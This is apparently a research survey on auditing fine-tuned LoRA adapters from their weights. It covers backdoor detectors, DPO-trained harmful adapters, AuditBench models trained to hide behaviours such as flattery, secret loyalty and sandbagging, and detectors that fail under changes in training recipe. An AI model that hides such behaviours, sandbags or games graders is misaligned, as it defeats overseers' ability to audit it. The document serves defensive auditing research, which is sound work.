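DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Reversing the preferences rewards the worse answer. For steering, Paul measured how the model's internal activity differs between contrasting cases and wrote that difference directly into B and A, without any training.

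The detector was logistic regression on the size, shape and direction of the updates. It separated healthy adapters from altered ones perfectly on 11 test adapters, and also separated every pair of the four main categories. But all the healthy adapters and none of the altered ones came from supervised training, so a detector that recognised only supervised training would have separated healthy from altered just as well.

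Comparing the two DPO groups is fairer because they had identical settings. The AUROC was again 1.00, on five test adapters. In a separate analysis, the direction along which the DPO updates varied most also separated the two objectives, and an adapter's position along it barely correlated with training length. This is reasonable evidence that the weights reflect more than training length.

Even so, the test was easier than it looks. The DPO adapters all had the same seed and ranged from 50 to 2,000 training steps, so a test adapter was probably similar to one in the training set that had trained for more or fewer steps. The two groups were also trained on different conversations, and Paul trained no DPO adapters on the same conversations without reversing the preferences. The classifier may therefore have recognised the conversations instead of the reversed preferences.

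### What an AUROC of 0.00 means

Paul then applied a detector trained on healthy and DPO adapters to the steering adapters. The AUROC was 0.00, while random guessing would give 0.5. An AUROC of zero means that the detector ranked every pair in the wrong order, so reversing its scores would give a perfect 1.00.

Lelle had a similar result with STRIP, an older method that runs the model. STRIP adds random harmless text to an input that contains the trigger and measures how much the answers vary. It treats low variation as suspicious because it assumes that a trigger keeps the answer the same. But the variation was higher for the three backdoored adapters (0.479 to 0.528) than for the three clean ones (0.088 to 0.263). The measurement separated the two groups perfectly, but STRIP's rule put all nine pairs of clean and backdoored adapters in the wrong order.

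A detector trained on weights can go wrong in the same way. Suppose healthy adapters have an effective rank of about 4 and DPO adapters about 6 (invented numbers). The detector would learn to treat a higher effective rank as more suspicious. A steering adapter puts nearly all its strength into one component, so its effective rank is about 1, and the detector would rate it safer than any healthy adapter. Paul's explanation is similar, since DPO updates spread over many directions and steering updates do not.

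A hub can't simply reverse the scores. It would need labeled adapters of the new kind to discover that the detector ranks them in the wrong order, and reversing the scores would make the detector fail on DPO adapters.

Paul describes the zero as every steering adapter scoring lower than every DPO adapter. Both groups are positives, so that comparison alone doesn't show whether the steering adapters scored below the healthy ones, which a hub would need to know. The steering adapters were also broken. At every strength Paul tried, they made the model repeat tokens instead of producing coherent text. The experiment shows that scores can become meaningless on an unfamiliar method, but a working adapter made by another method might rank differently.

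### What the correlation with harm shows

Paul also gave 330 harmful requests to models with the healthy adapters and with the two main groups of DPO adapters, 24 adapters in all. The detector's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the share of requests the model complied with, so the detector seems to measure how harmful an adapter is.

However, the healthy adapters all had scores near 0.001 and the DPO adapters near 0.999, so the scores are little more than yes-or-no labels. With ten healthy adapters and 14 DPO ones, a yes-or-no label could reach a correlation of 0.85 if every DPO adapter complied more often than every healthy one. A detector could therefore reach a correlation of 0.72 without being able to grade harm.

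On average, models with healthy adapters complied with 11.2% of the harmful requests, those with "more harmful" adapters with 26.6%, and those with "less helpful" adapters with 15.3%. The detector rated both DPO groups as almost certainly altered, although the "less helpful" group's compliance rate was only 4.1 percentage points above the healthy group's. A hub that used the detector to flag harmful compliance would therefore get many false positives from the "less helpful" group, though Paul points out that a test of harmful compliance may be the wrong way to measure lost helpfulness.

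Within the "more harmful" group, compliance had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with the size of the update and 0.986 with the number of training steps. Longer training made the updates larger and the models more harmful, so size indicated harm only because Paul already knew the training objective. An adapter trained for a long time on cookery advice could have an update just as large.

### Learning the recipe instead of the behaviour

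Suriyakumar and colleagues warned that a classifier can succeed by detecting traces of the training recipe. The recipe includes the base model, rank, training method, data source, learning rate, training length and seed, and some of these can affect the weights more than the target behaviour does.

Suppose a researcher collects 100 agent adapters, all trained by RL for 2,000 steps, and 100 chat adapters, all trained on example answers for 200 steps. A classifier trained on a random four fifths of them learns to detect long training. The remaining fifth has the same pattern, so the AUROC on it is 1.00. The researcher then tests the classifier on 50 chat adapters with long training and 50 agent adapters with short training. Every agent adapter scores below every chat adapter, so the AUROC is 0.00. The first test could not have revealed the problem because the original 200 adapters included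 neither combination.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tested a backdoor detector on small, fully fine-tuned language models. The detector produced no false positives on clean models from a single training recipe, but two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models reduced the false positives from two out of six to none, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run. Such a correction works when somebody knows which part of the recipe is interfering with the detector and can cancel its effect.

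Language models that read weights may have the same problem. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes giving Claude Opus 5.5 the raw weights of small image classifiers. The model recovered some real structure, but its success seems to depend on recognising familiar designs, datasets and training conventions.

If most agents on a hub come from long RL runs, a recipe detector that recognizes those runs will find most agents, which could help the hub decide which adapters to test first. But it would also flag adapters trained by RL on mathematics and miss agents trained by imitation. Its accuracy would fall whenever the usual way of training agents changed, even if no publisher was trying to avoid detection.

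### Holding out whole groups

Reese and colleagues distinguish two ways a detector can be too narrow. An over-fitted detector has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones from the same source. An over-specialised detector does well on new examples from that source but badly on examples from other sources. A test set drawn at random from the original source reveals over-fitting but not over-specialisation.

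They looked for the second by running detectors from three successive rounds of an image-classifier competition on the models from the other rounds. One team's detector did well on round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. Another team's later submissions did well on rounds 2 and 4 and reasonably well on round 3, so broader detectors were possible. The programme included detectors that run the model, so these results aren't specifically about detectors that only read weights.

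Retraining on each new population doesn't always help either. One weights-only method in the programme had an AUROC of 0.96 on a round of object-detection models but 0.52 on a later round with the same kind of task, where the best other method reached 0.93. On small image classifiers trained from scratch, however, the same family of methods scored up to 0.99 even when the triggers in the test set differed from those in the training set.

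For an agency detector, the equivalent tests would leave out every adapter with a given property during training and use only those adapters for testing. The test group must contain both agents and harmless adapters, or the detector could again succeed by recognising the group. Possible tests include:

| Held out | Train on | Test on |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama and Qwen adapters | Gemma adapters |
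| Rank | ranks 8 and 16 | rank 64 |
| Training method | agents and chat adapters trained by imitation | RL adapters for agent tasks and for mathematics |
| Data source | browsing and coding agents, ordinary web and coding adapters | calendar agents, ordinary calendar assistants |

The first test works for a detector based on summary statistics but not for one that uses raw directions, because different base models have matrices of different sizes and use different internal directions. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues could run this test on the adapters they already have by training a detector on two families and testing it on the third.

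Each test should report the AUROC, which shows whether the detector still ranks agent adapters above others, and the false-positive and detection rates at the original threshold, which show whether it would work without adjustment. The detector would pass on the first measure and fail on the second in Lelle's rank experiment, and it would fail on both with the larger Qwen model. Researchers should also report each held-out group separately, because a detector that scores 1.00 on three training methods and 0.00 on a fourth averages 0.75, which hides the failure on the fourth.

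Researchers who train their own adapters can also repeat Unterthiner and colleagues' comparison by predicting the label from the training settings alone. If this works as well as predicting it from the weights, results on these adapters can't show that the detector has learned anything about agency.

Failing on a new training method or data source matters more than failing on a new rank or base model. A hub can read an adapter's rank from the file and usually knows its base model, so it could maintain a separate detector for each common combination, although this would require building many populations of adapters. It generally can't verify what the publisher says about the training method and data. An agency detector therefore has to work on methods and data sources that were absent from its training set, and Paul's detector scored zero on the training-method test.

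## Describing an adapter in words instead of sorting it into classes

Every detector so far answers one question, which its makers fixed when they chose the labels. To answer another question, a hub would need new labels and often new adapters. Some researchers have therefore trained language models to answer, in ordinary sentences, open questions about an adapter, such as what its training data was about or whether it causes unusual behaviour.

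These methods differ in whether they run the adapted model. *LoRAcles* (De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) gives the adapter's weights to a separate reader, so the adapted model never runs. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) attaches a second adapter that makes the adapted model produce the description. This method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), runs the adapted model only to answer a question, which takes much less compute than an agent test and doesn't require tools or guessing a secret trigger.

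### How weights become input

A transformer keeps an internal state at each position in the text, a long vector that every layer reads and adds to. Many of an update's singular directions have the same number of entries as this vector, so a LoRAcle inserts them where the model's own internal state would normally be.

The project's page for a *LoRAcle* built on Qwen3-Coder-30B, a coding model whose internal state has 2,048 numbers, gives the steps:

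1. Find the 16 strongest components of the update for each of seven kinds of matrix in each of the 48 layers. That makes 16 × 7 × 48 = 5,376 components.
2. Keep one direction from each component. Five kinds of matrix take the internal state as their input, so the method keeps their input directions. The other two write to the internal state, so it keeps their output directions.
3. Write a prompt with 5,376 placeholder marks, followed by a question.
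4. After the second layer, stretch each direction to the length of the internal state at its placeholder and add the two. If the state is (3, 4), with length 5, and the direction is (1, 0), the new state is (8, 4).
5. Let the model generate an answer as usual.

The stretching removes the singular values and keeps only their order, so a lightly trained adapter looks the same as a heavily trained one with the same directions. The sign is lost too, so the LoRAcle would describe an adapter and its exact opposite in the same words.

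Most of the directions also come from the input side, which was less informative in the UK study of image adapters. The adapters for this LoRAcle trained for only 16 steps, so their input directions may still contain a lot of randomness from the starting values in A.

Language models can read the raw weights of very small networks directly. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* cites Weight Oracles, language models that learned to simulate small transformers from their weights with up to 99% accuracy, helped by code for some operations.

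### Training answers without human labels

Training a LoRAcle requires thousands of adapters whose contents are already known. De Schamphelaere and colleagues train each adapter on a few documents from ordinary pre-training text, so they know what it learned without having to study it. The LoRAcle then learns to answer questions about those documents from the adapter's weights.

The project's published training data, also called *LoRAcles*, has about 27,600 adapters, each trained on 1 to 22 web documents. One was trained on an article about living with asthma. It is paired with a brief question about what the model learned to know or do, and an answer that summarises the article's advice on inhalers and dust. Other questions call for a short topic, a list, a yes or no, or a specific fact.

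The LoRAcle could produce a fluent answer without using the weights, by guessing from the sort of answers it saw in training. The page for the coding model reports a good test of this on 181 new adapters. Given an adapter's own directions, the LoRAcle assigned each token of the correct answer a probability of about 17% (a geometric mean, calculated from the reported loss). This fell to 8% with random directions and 7% with another adapter's directions. Because another adapter's directions lowered the probability more than random ones did, the LoRAcle must have been relying on what the directions contained.

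The test is worth running every time. *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)*, from ceselder, the Hugging Face account that publishes these LoRAcles, describes a LoRAcle for a different base model. At the default injection strength, the correct adapter's directions gave no better predictions than another adapter's. Doubling the strength fixed this, and the LoRAcle could then identify an adapter trained on stone-crushing machinery, though it sometimes got specific names wrong.

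### AuditBench

The methods in this section are all tested on AuditBench, a difficult benchmark that Anthropic describes as a set of 56 language models, each fine-tuned to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and then trained not to confess to it. The behaviours include flattery, self-promotion, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country.

Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from example conversations and two from synthetic documents. Both models in each pair were then trained not to confess, one by supervised training and the other by KTO, a relative of DPO that doesn't need paired good and bad examples. According to *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a forum post, all 56 models use LoRA, so a weights-only method can be applied to them. The original models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and a second set uses Qwen3-14B.

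AuditBench's 56 models provide less evidence than 56 independent tests would, because a tool that recognises flattery in one of the four models that flatter will probably recognise it in some of the other three. It is safer to count them as 14 tests, one for each behaviour.

### How well LoRAcles do

De Schamphelaere and colleagues report the best results so far on AuditBench and the first real success at naming backdoor triggers that depend on a prompt's meaning. They could also describe some behaviours of fully fine-tuned models.

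One published LoRAcle, ceselder's *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, reads Qwen3-14B adapters. At least one of its six answers per model was right for 27 of the 56 models (48.2%). But only 13.1% of individual answers were right, so a person with no way to check the six answers would mostly be reading wrong ones.

Even the 48.2% is probably a little high. It comes from the training checkpoint that scored best on AuditBench itself, and another evaluation with the same number of directions gave 35.7%. Scores also rise by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5 if the grader uses a loose paraphrase of the hidden behaviour instead of the official description.

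Using only the strongest direction from each matrix gave 8.9%, compared with 28.6% for eight directions and 42.9% for 48. The UK detector needed only the strongest direction to identify a picture's subject, but a language model's behaviour seems to be spread over more directions, at least as far as this LoRAcle could read it.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues found that performance rose smoothly with the number of training adapters, up to 100,000, and think the method may need refinement to go further. A smaller comparison on the project's page *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras* looks bumpier:

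| Training adapters | Training steps | AuditBench models with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 625 | 14.3% |
| 5,000 | 1,250 | 25.0% |
| 7,500 | 1,875 | 19.6% |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 23.2% |
| 25,000 | 3,125 | 30.4% |

The page presents the number of adapters as the only thing that changed, but the number of training steps also rose fivefold, so some of the improvement may come from longer training.

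De Schamphelaere and colleagues acknowledge that LoRAcles often give made-up answers and detect only the most salient changes, which limits their use on adapters that do more than one narrow task. Both limits matter to a hub. For example, if a publisher trained an adapter mostly on recipes and partly on recorded agent sessions, a LoRAcle could well describe only the recipes.

### Getting the description from the adapted model

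Goel and colleagues start with a base model M and many fine-tuned versions of it, M₁ to Mₙ. Each version comes with a question qᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ. They train one new adapter, A, which they attach to every version in turn. The objective is to minimise

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yᵢ,ₜ | qᵢ, yᵢ,₍<ₜ₎),

where P comes from Mᵢ with A attached, and yᵢ,ₜ is the t-th piece of the answer. In words, A should make each version assign a high probability to the correct description of itself. Suppose an answer has two pieces, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.8. The loss is −log 0.5 − log 0.8 ≈ 0.92, and it would be zero if both probabilities were 1. Training changes only A.

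For their main experiment, they made 4,760 rank-1 adapters. Each one made the model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, only after a secret three-digit code. They trained A on 4,660 of these adapters and tested it on the other 100. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Method, on Qwen3-4B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking the adapted model directly | 1.21 |
| Asking it 20 ordinary questions and guessing the topic | 1.38 |
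| DIT | 4.76 |

DIT did about as well as asking each of the 20 questions with the secret code in front. It also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, scoring 4.66 with the character at the start of the prompt and 4.58 at a random position.

But when Goel and colleagues trained another version to report the trigger's three digits, it got none of the 100 right on any of five base models. They suggest that bringing out a hidden behaviour may be easier than finding the input that activates it.

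DIT also covers a narrower range of questions than its name suggests. Each version worked only on the task it was trained for, so it was in effect a classifier with a very large number of classes. The version trained to report the headline behind a set of news stories scored 4.22 on that task but only 1.22 on hidden topics, which is no better than asking directly. The version trained on topics did almost as badly on headlines.

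### Widening the range of behaviours

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used the same basic method with a larger base model and more varied training behaviours. They trained their main version on about 600 fine-tuned models in six categories, including backdoors, odd habits, rules of thumb and harmful role-play. They then used DPO to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.

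On AuditBench, an AI investigator equipped with the introspection adapter questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. At least one guess was right 59% of the time. The next-best tool reached 53%, and the best earlier tool that looks inside the model reached 44%. Without the investigator, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

It could also detect some behaviours unlike those in its training. Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The tool identified that seven of them would comply with harmful requests, but it never mentioned the cipher. Another model had learned dozens of habits that exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers. The tool reported 16 of 52 habits but not the goal behind them.

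The main weakness is false positives. When a model has none of the behaviours from the training set, the introspection adapter tends to report one of them anyway. The mix of training behaviours also affects the answers. Adding harmless role-play to the mix cut the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because it biased the tool towards describing models as harmless. It would be hard to choose the right mix for a hub, where the share of agents is unknown and may be small.

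*WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) addresses the separate problem that the describing adapter memorises its training models. By step 300, it had trained on each of the 520 models about 18 times, its training loss was close to zero, and its performance on AuditBench had stopped improving.

Their solution is to make new training models by averaging the weights of existing ones. If one model flatters people and another sneaks errors into spelling corrections, their average should do some of both. A language model combines the descriptions of the two original models into one for the describing adapter to learn. This takes very little compute because nobody has to fine-tune another model.

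On AuditBench, averaging raised the share of correct answers by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% to 20%. The gain was 7.3 points for models trained on conversations and then with KTO, but only 0.4 points for those trained on documents and with KTO.

Averaging also helped with the kind of change in training recipe that made the backdoor detectors fail. Boëlle and colleagues trained a describing adapter on rank-1 adapters for ordinary language tasks and tested it on rank-64 ones. Its mean score out of 5 was 4.19 with averaging and 3.89 without. Adding random noise to the weights did not help, and randomly rescaling them helped only a little. Boëlle and colleagues still expect larger changes, such as going from supervised training to RL, to be difficult.

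The AuditBench scores for these methods look far apart, but much of the difference comes from what counts as a success:

| Method | Base model | Runs the adapted model? | What has to be right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection adapter with an investigator | Llama 3.3 70B | yes | one of ten guesses | 59% |
| Dynamic-rank LoRAcle | Qwen3-14B | no | one of six answers | 48% |
| Dynamic-rank LoRAcle | Qwen3-14B | no | a single answer | 13% |
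| WaXup | Qwen3-14B | yes | a single answer | about 20% |
| WaXup's baseline, without averaging | Qwen3-14B | yes | a single answer | about 15% |

The two single-answer results for Qwen3-14B without averaging are similar, so not running the model may reduce accuracy only slightly. The comparison is rough, though, because the questions and graders differed. Boëlle and colleagues suggest using their averaging to train LoRAcles as well.

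### Interpreting singular directions without a trained describer

*Watch the Weights* takes a simpler approach that doesn't require a population of labeled adapters. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and finds the strongest singular directions of the difference. These steps use only the weights, but working out what the resulting vectors mean requires running the model. The method measures how closely the model's activations align with each direction as it processes text. Text that produces unusually close alignment shows what the direction responds to, and the same measurement can warn of a hidden behaviour while the model is in use.

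*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reduces each weight change to its strongest direction, which isolates the implanted behaviour. Somebody still has to run the reduced model to see what the behaviour is.

One can translate the directions straight into words without running anything, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did to find pieces of "HACKED", but the results can easily mislead. *From LoRA to Language* (2026), which is about recovering written skill instructions from adapters, tried this on a set of adapters, some of them trained to play household text games. Most of the game's command words ranked first somewhere in every adapter, so finding them revealed nothing about a particular one.

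### Nobody seems to have asked about agency

No published test of these tools measures whether an adapter makes a model act over many steps. Goel and colleagues asked about topics and headlines. Neither the training categories for introspection adapters nor the AuditBench behaviours they describe include agency. In one of those behaviours, the model writes code that only passes the given tests and presents it as a full solution, but that is a matter of honesty, not agency. The sample questions for LoRAcles are about facts and subjects.

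The closest work tries to describe the task an adapter performs. In *LoL LoRAcle v1*, ceselder trained a LoRAcle on questions about 1,130 adapters for ordinary language tasks and held out another 40. Its loss on held-out questions fell from 4.09 to 1.32, so it learned something, but the loss doesn't measure how often its answers are right. Boëlle and colleagues used similar tasks, such as translating from Gujarati to Marathi. Each of these tasks takes a single response. Every task description in their test had also appeared in training with another adapter, so they didn't test whether the tool could describe a new task.

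Shenoy and colleagues came closest to asking about a capability. They tested two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to hide abilities by doing badly on purpose. The introspection adapter's answers described this behaviour 33.0% of the time for these models and 15.8% of the time for AuditBench models, which don't do it. The signal is real but weak, though ten earlier methods had failed to identify the two models reliably. The test also concerns whether a model is hiding an ability, not whether an adapter added one.

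A more basic problem with using LoRAcles to detect agency is that their training answers summarise documents. "Software agents that browse the web" would be a fair summary of both news articles about AI agents and recorded agent sessions, but only an adapter trained on the sessions is likely to make the model better at browsing. Errand, the invented adapter that learned by RL from a program checking its work, had no documents to summarise, so the correct answer for it would have to come from measuring its capability gain.

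Asking a yes-or-no question doesn't avoid this problem. In the preview of the LoRAcles training data, the answer to all four yes-or-no questions is yes. If the rest are similar, a LoRAcle could learn to answer yes to almost any such question.

A proper test would need adapters with measured gains and training answers based on those gains. It should also include harmless adapters trained on articles about agents, which a LoRAcle could easily mistake for adapters that make a model an agent. Each adapter's score would be the probability that the LoRAcle answers "yes". Researchers could calculate an AUROC from these scores and compare it with that of logistic regression on the same adapters. The LoRAcle might not do any better than logistic regression on this one question.

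## What the weights of agent-trained adapters reveal

Few of the adapters described so far involve agents. The most direct evidence on those that do comes from *From LoRA to Language*, published in November 2026. The paper is about recovering the written instructions behind an adapter rather than detecting agency, and it compares methods that only read the weights with methods that run the adapted model. Some of its adapters are for agents, including one that more than triples a model's success at a household game.

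### Skills and the adapters made from them

Developers often give an agent skills. Each skill is a document of a few hundred to a few thousand words on how to handle one kind of task, such as reviewing code. The document is normally part of the prompt, so the model processes it again at every step. Compiling the document into an adapter saves that work.

*LatentSkill* (2026) describes a compiler that turns a skill document into a rank-8 adapter for Qwen3-8B. The compiler is built from a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs another network's weights. Its training has two stages. In the first, which uses about 171,000 documents, the adapted model has to write out the document without having it in the prompt, so the text can reach the model only through the adapter. In the second, the adapted model imitates recorded agent sessions, 237 from ALFWorld and 500 from answering questions with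 a search tool. ALFWorld is a text game in which the player types commands to do household chores, such as finding a mug, heating it and putting it on a shelf. On the game's unseen test set, the adapters raised the success rate from 47.0% to 69.4%. Putting the document in the prompt gave 56.0%.

In *Parametric Skills*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) built a similar compiler. Its adapters raised Qwen3.5-4B's success rate on ALFWorld from 26.6% to 90.2%. But on SkillEval, a broader test of using skills in agent tasks, a later version of the compiler scored 57.8, against 58.6 for the model with no adapter. Whether adapters like these make a model an agent therefore seems to depend on the test.

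Other methods train the adapter to reproduce answers or actions rather than the document itself. Zhang and Qi (2026), in *Skill-to-LoRA*, had a model answer requests with the document in its prompt, then trained an adapter to give the same answers without it. *From History to State* (2026) uses no document and trains one adapter for each family of tasks on the actions taken in successful sessions.

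An adapter that learned to print its document contains the text, so reading the adapter means extracting that text. If an adapter learned only from answers or actions, as one trained on agent sessions does, a reader has to infer the instructions from their effects. *From LoRA to Language* calls this second kind behavioural adapters and considers them the common case in practice.

### Naming a skill without learning what it says

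The main weights-only tests used adapters that LatentSkill's compiler produced after it had learned to store documents but before it was trained on agent sessions. A small transformer learned to match adapters to documents from 10,500 pairs. For each of 37 new adapters, it then picked the correct document out of 237 candidates. The correct document was always among the candidates, so the test doesn't show what the method would do with an adapter whose document is unavailable.

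A simpler method, which needs no training, ranks the words in the model's vocabulary by how closely they match the adapter's output directions. Of an adapter's top 40 words, 73% occurred in its own document and 11% in other test documents. On 537 new adapters, a score based on these words distinguished an adapter's own document from the most similar other document with an AUROC of 0.905.

Getting those words requires first subtracting the average of many adapters, because the updates for different skills are mostly alike. Among 20 test adapters, the average cosine similarity between the updates for two skills was 0.878. If all the updates are the same size, subtracting their average leaves (1 − 0.878) × 19/20 ≈ 0.116 of their energy (squared size), which matches the 11.6% that *From LoRA to Language* reports.

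A single compiler produced all 20 adapters, so the large part they share could be something it puts into every adapter rather than what makes a model an agent. Separately trained adapters look quite different. In *Capability Vectors*, the developer AlexWortega trained 28 adapters for Qwen3-4B on the same mathematics problems. Two runs that differed only in their random seed had a low cosine similarity, but their strongest output directions agreed almost perfectly, at 0.99. This fits the UK study's explanation that the random starting values in A scramble the input side.

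Recovering what a document says was much harder than naming it. *From LoRA to Language* measures this by having a writer model assign a probability to the true document, first with the correct adapter and then with another skill's adapter. If the correct adapter raises the log-probability by G per token, it contributes 1,000 × G/ln 2 bits over 1,000 tokens. For a network that learned to turn the complete adapter into a prompt for the writer, G was 0.001, or about 1.4 bits per 1,000 tokens. The best of five versions reached 0.006, or about 9 bits, which is still less than the 13.4 bits needed to identify which of the 11,000 training skills an adapter contains.

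The table adds the share of each document's key instructions that the writer recovered, according to an AI judge.

| Method | Runs the adapted model? | Bits per 1,000 tokens | Instructions recovered | With the wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned map from the weights | no | about 1 | 20.9% | 23.1% |
| Keywords | no | 120 | 16.1% | 3.3% |
| Keywords and similar instructions | no | 180 | 22.3% | 1.6% |
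| Executing Writer | yes | about 5,200 | 38.7–43.7% | 1.3–1.5% |

The learned map did no better with the correct adapter than with the wrong one, so its 20.9% must come from generic advice that fits many skills. Without the wrong-adapter control, a reader could easily take a fluent, plausible document as evidence that the method works.

The Executing Writer attaches the skill adapter to its base model and trains a second, small adapter on top, so that the adapted model writes the document. Its gain of 5,200 bits over a wrong adapter is somewhat inflated, because a wrong adapter makes the model assign high probability to a different document. Compared with no skill adapter, the gain is about 2,000 bits, more than ten times what any weights-only method achieved.

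The weights may still contain more than one readable bit. With only eight training skills to distinguish, the learned map used the adapters perfectly. A better encoder might do the same for thousands of skills, but nobody has built one.

Running the model this way didn't help with behavioural adapters. The Executing Writer recovered 1–2% of the instructions from adapters trained only on answers for 41 skills. The adapters did work, since attaching them gave 47–58% of the improvement that came from putting the original document in the prompt. A writer trained on 45 behavioural adapters recovered about 7%.

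### The household-game adapter

The clearest agent example in *From LoRA to Language* is a rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained for one pass on 1,477 expert games of ALFWorld. It raised the success rate on 134 new games from about 25% to 81%, though results varied a lot by type of chore.

| Chore | Games | Base model | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object | 24 | 50% | 100% |
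| Examine an object under a lamp | 18 | 6% | 56% |
| Clean and place | 31 | 16% | 100% |
| Heat and place | 23 | 39% | 100% |
| Cool and place | 21 | 19% | 100% |
| Move two objects | 17 | 24% | 0% |

A gain of about 55 points would pass any sensible threshold, but the adapter made the model worse at moving two objects. Someone who labeled the adapter using only the 17 two-object games would conclude that it harms the model's agency.

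The gain also depends on how much help the base model gets. With three expert games in its prompt, the model without the adapter won 68–71% of the test games. The adapter's gain over that baseline is only 10 to 13 points. With a threshold of 20 points, the adapter would therefore be labeled positive if the base model had a plain prompt, but negative if its prompt included the expert games. Much of the adapter's effect was probably to bring out an ability the model nearly had already.

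Researchers also had a Claude agent play games using both the base model and the adapted model, compare their moves and write a skill document from the differences. With these documents, the base model won 58% of games, recovering more than half of the adapter's gain. But it won 52% with documents written from an unrelated adapter. When the agent could also test its drafts against the game's reward, documents written without any adapter did as well (67%) as those written from the real one (65%). The games involve household chores, which are easy to guess, so a capable writer can produce decent advice without learning much from the adapter.

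The results were different for an adapter that converts commands for Docker, a tool for packaging software, into configuration files. An adapter is most informative when its behaviour is hard to guess, and this one's outputs follow arbitrary conventions, such as a fixed project name. Documents written from the real adapter gave an exact match 21% of the time, compared with 0% for documents written from the wrong adapter.

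### Finding a hidden rule

*From LoRA to Language* therefore also tests two ALFWorld adapters with hidden rules, each trained on games with one pointless step added. Adapter A types "inventory" just before the winning move, and adapter B types "look" right after it first picks something up. Adapter A won while following its rule in 87% of test games, and adapter B did so in 85%. The base model never did.

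Translating the strongest directions of the weight updates into words didn't single out these rules, because in every adapter most of the game's command words came first in at least one ranked list of words. This is partly because there are so many lists. The method reads two matrices in each of the model's 28 layers, and each matrix has up to 16 directions with two possible signs, which gives up to 1,792 lists per adapter.

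Researchers had more success with activations, the model's internal states while it runs. At 200 points in the game, they subtracted the base model's state from the adapted model's. They averaged these differences for each adapter, then subtracted the average across all three ALFWorld adapters. For adapter A, "inventory" then ranked first at layer 26, but 447th and 5,113th for the other two. For adapter B, "look" ranked first at layer 24, compared with 222nd and 4,400th. They chose the layers after seeing the results, but with 28 layers to choose from and thousands of words to rank, luck is an unlikely explanation.

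This doesn't mean that the rule is absent from the weights, since the weights are the only thing that differs between the models. Keeping only part of adapter A's update shows roughly where it is:

| Part of the update kept | Games won | Games won while following the rule |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 90% | 90% |
| Feed-forward blocks only | 92% | 92% |
| Attention only | 77% | 7% |
| Layers 0–8 only | 48% | 0% |
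| Layers 9–18 only | 83% | 52% |

The ability to play the game survives in several parts of the update, while the rule is mostly in the feed-forward blocks of the middle and later layers. A detector that uses only attention matrices, like the backdoor detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, might still detect that an adapter plays household games, but it would have little chance of finding this rule.

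Paul also compared weights with activations for the adapters trained on different objectives. Both carried information about the objective, but they shared almost no geometric structure (their cosine was about 0.1). Combining them may therefore be worthwhile, as the UK study found for image adapters.

A hub that wants to know whether an adapter trains a model to act may only need to recognise the kind of adapter, not recover its exact instructions. A list of command words might be a useful clue, but nobody has checked how useful, because the three adapters in this comparison had all learned to play the game. An adapter that only answers questions about ALFWorld might bring up the same words. Recognising the kind of adapter also wouldn't reveal the details that could matter most, such as whether a coding agent copies private files to a stranger just before it finishes.

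### What agent training does to the weights

An agency detector would work best if agent training left a consistent mark on the weights. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, although they used full fine-tuning rather than adapters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, in several ways. Policy training used RL to reward finished chores, and world-model training taught the model to predict how the game would respond to each command.

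| Training | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| World model, by RL | 32.7% |
| Policy, by RL | 78.3% |
| World model and then policy, both by RL | 84.4% |

A world model trained by imitation won only 2.1% of games in the harder test set, against 15.6% for the untrained model. Its update had the lowest effective rank of all the world models compared. Yet among the world models trained by RL, those with lower effective rank were more successful. A detector that learned this pattern from the RL-trained models would therefore give the imitation-trained model the best score, even though it was the worst agent.

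Some evidence also suggests that the strongest output direction, which was enough for the UK image detector, would not be enough for agents. When Xu and colleagues kept only the strongest component of the policy update in each matrix, success fell nearly to the level of the world model alone. They also compared policy training that started from the original model with policy training that started from the world model. Both taught the same game with the same reward, but the strongest output directions of the two updates had an average overlap of only 0.04, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The input directions overlapped more, at 0.63, but LoRA's random starting values affect the input side, so it is unclear whether adapters would show the same similarity.

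An adapter's effect also depends on the size of its weights. *LatentSkill* multiplied its adapters by different constants and measured success on unseen ALFWorld games. The model won 47.0% of games with no adapter, 70.9% with the adapter at half strength, and 8.2% with it at 1.2 times full strength. The UK detector and the LoRAcles use only the directions of the weights, so they would give the same result at both strengths.

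But the size of an update also depends on the training method. In AlexWortega's experiment, the updates from RL on the model's own attempts were about ten times smaller than those from imitation and almost perpendicular to them, with a cosine of about 0.02. All of these adapters were trained on mathematics, and the RL ones left accuracy on school math problems almost unchanged at 93.7%. This is one developer's project on one base model, but it suggests that a classifier could easily label an adapter as agentic just because it was trained with RL.

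### No published detector for agency

As of early December 2026, no published detector seems to have been trained to separate adapters that make a model an agent from those that don't. *W2T* predicts accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and Paul's classifier identifies training objectives.

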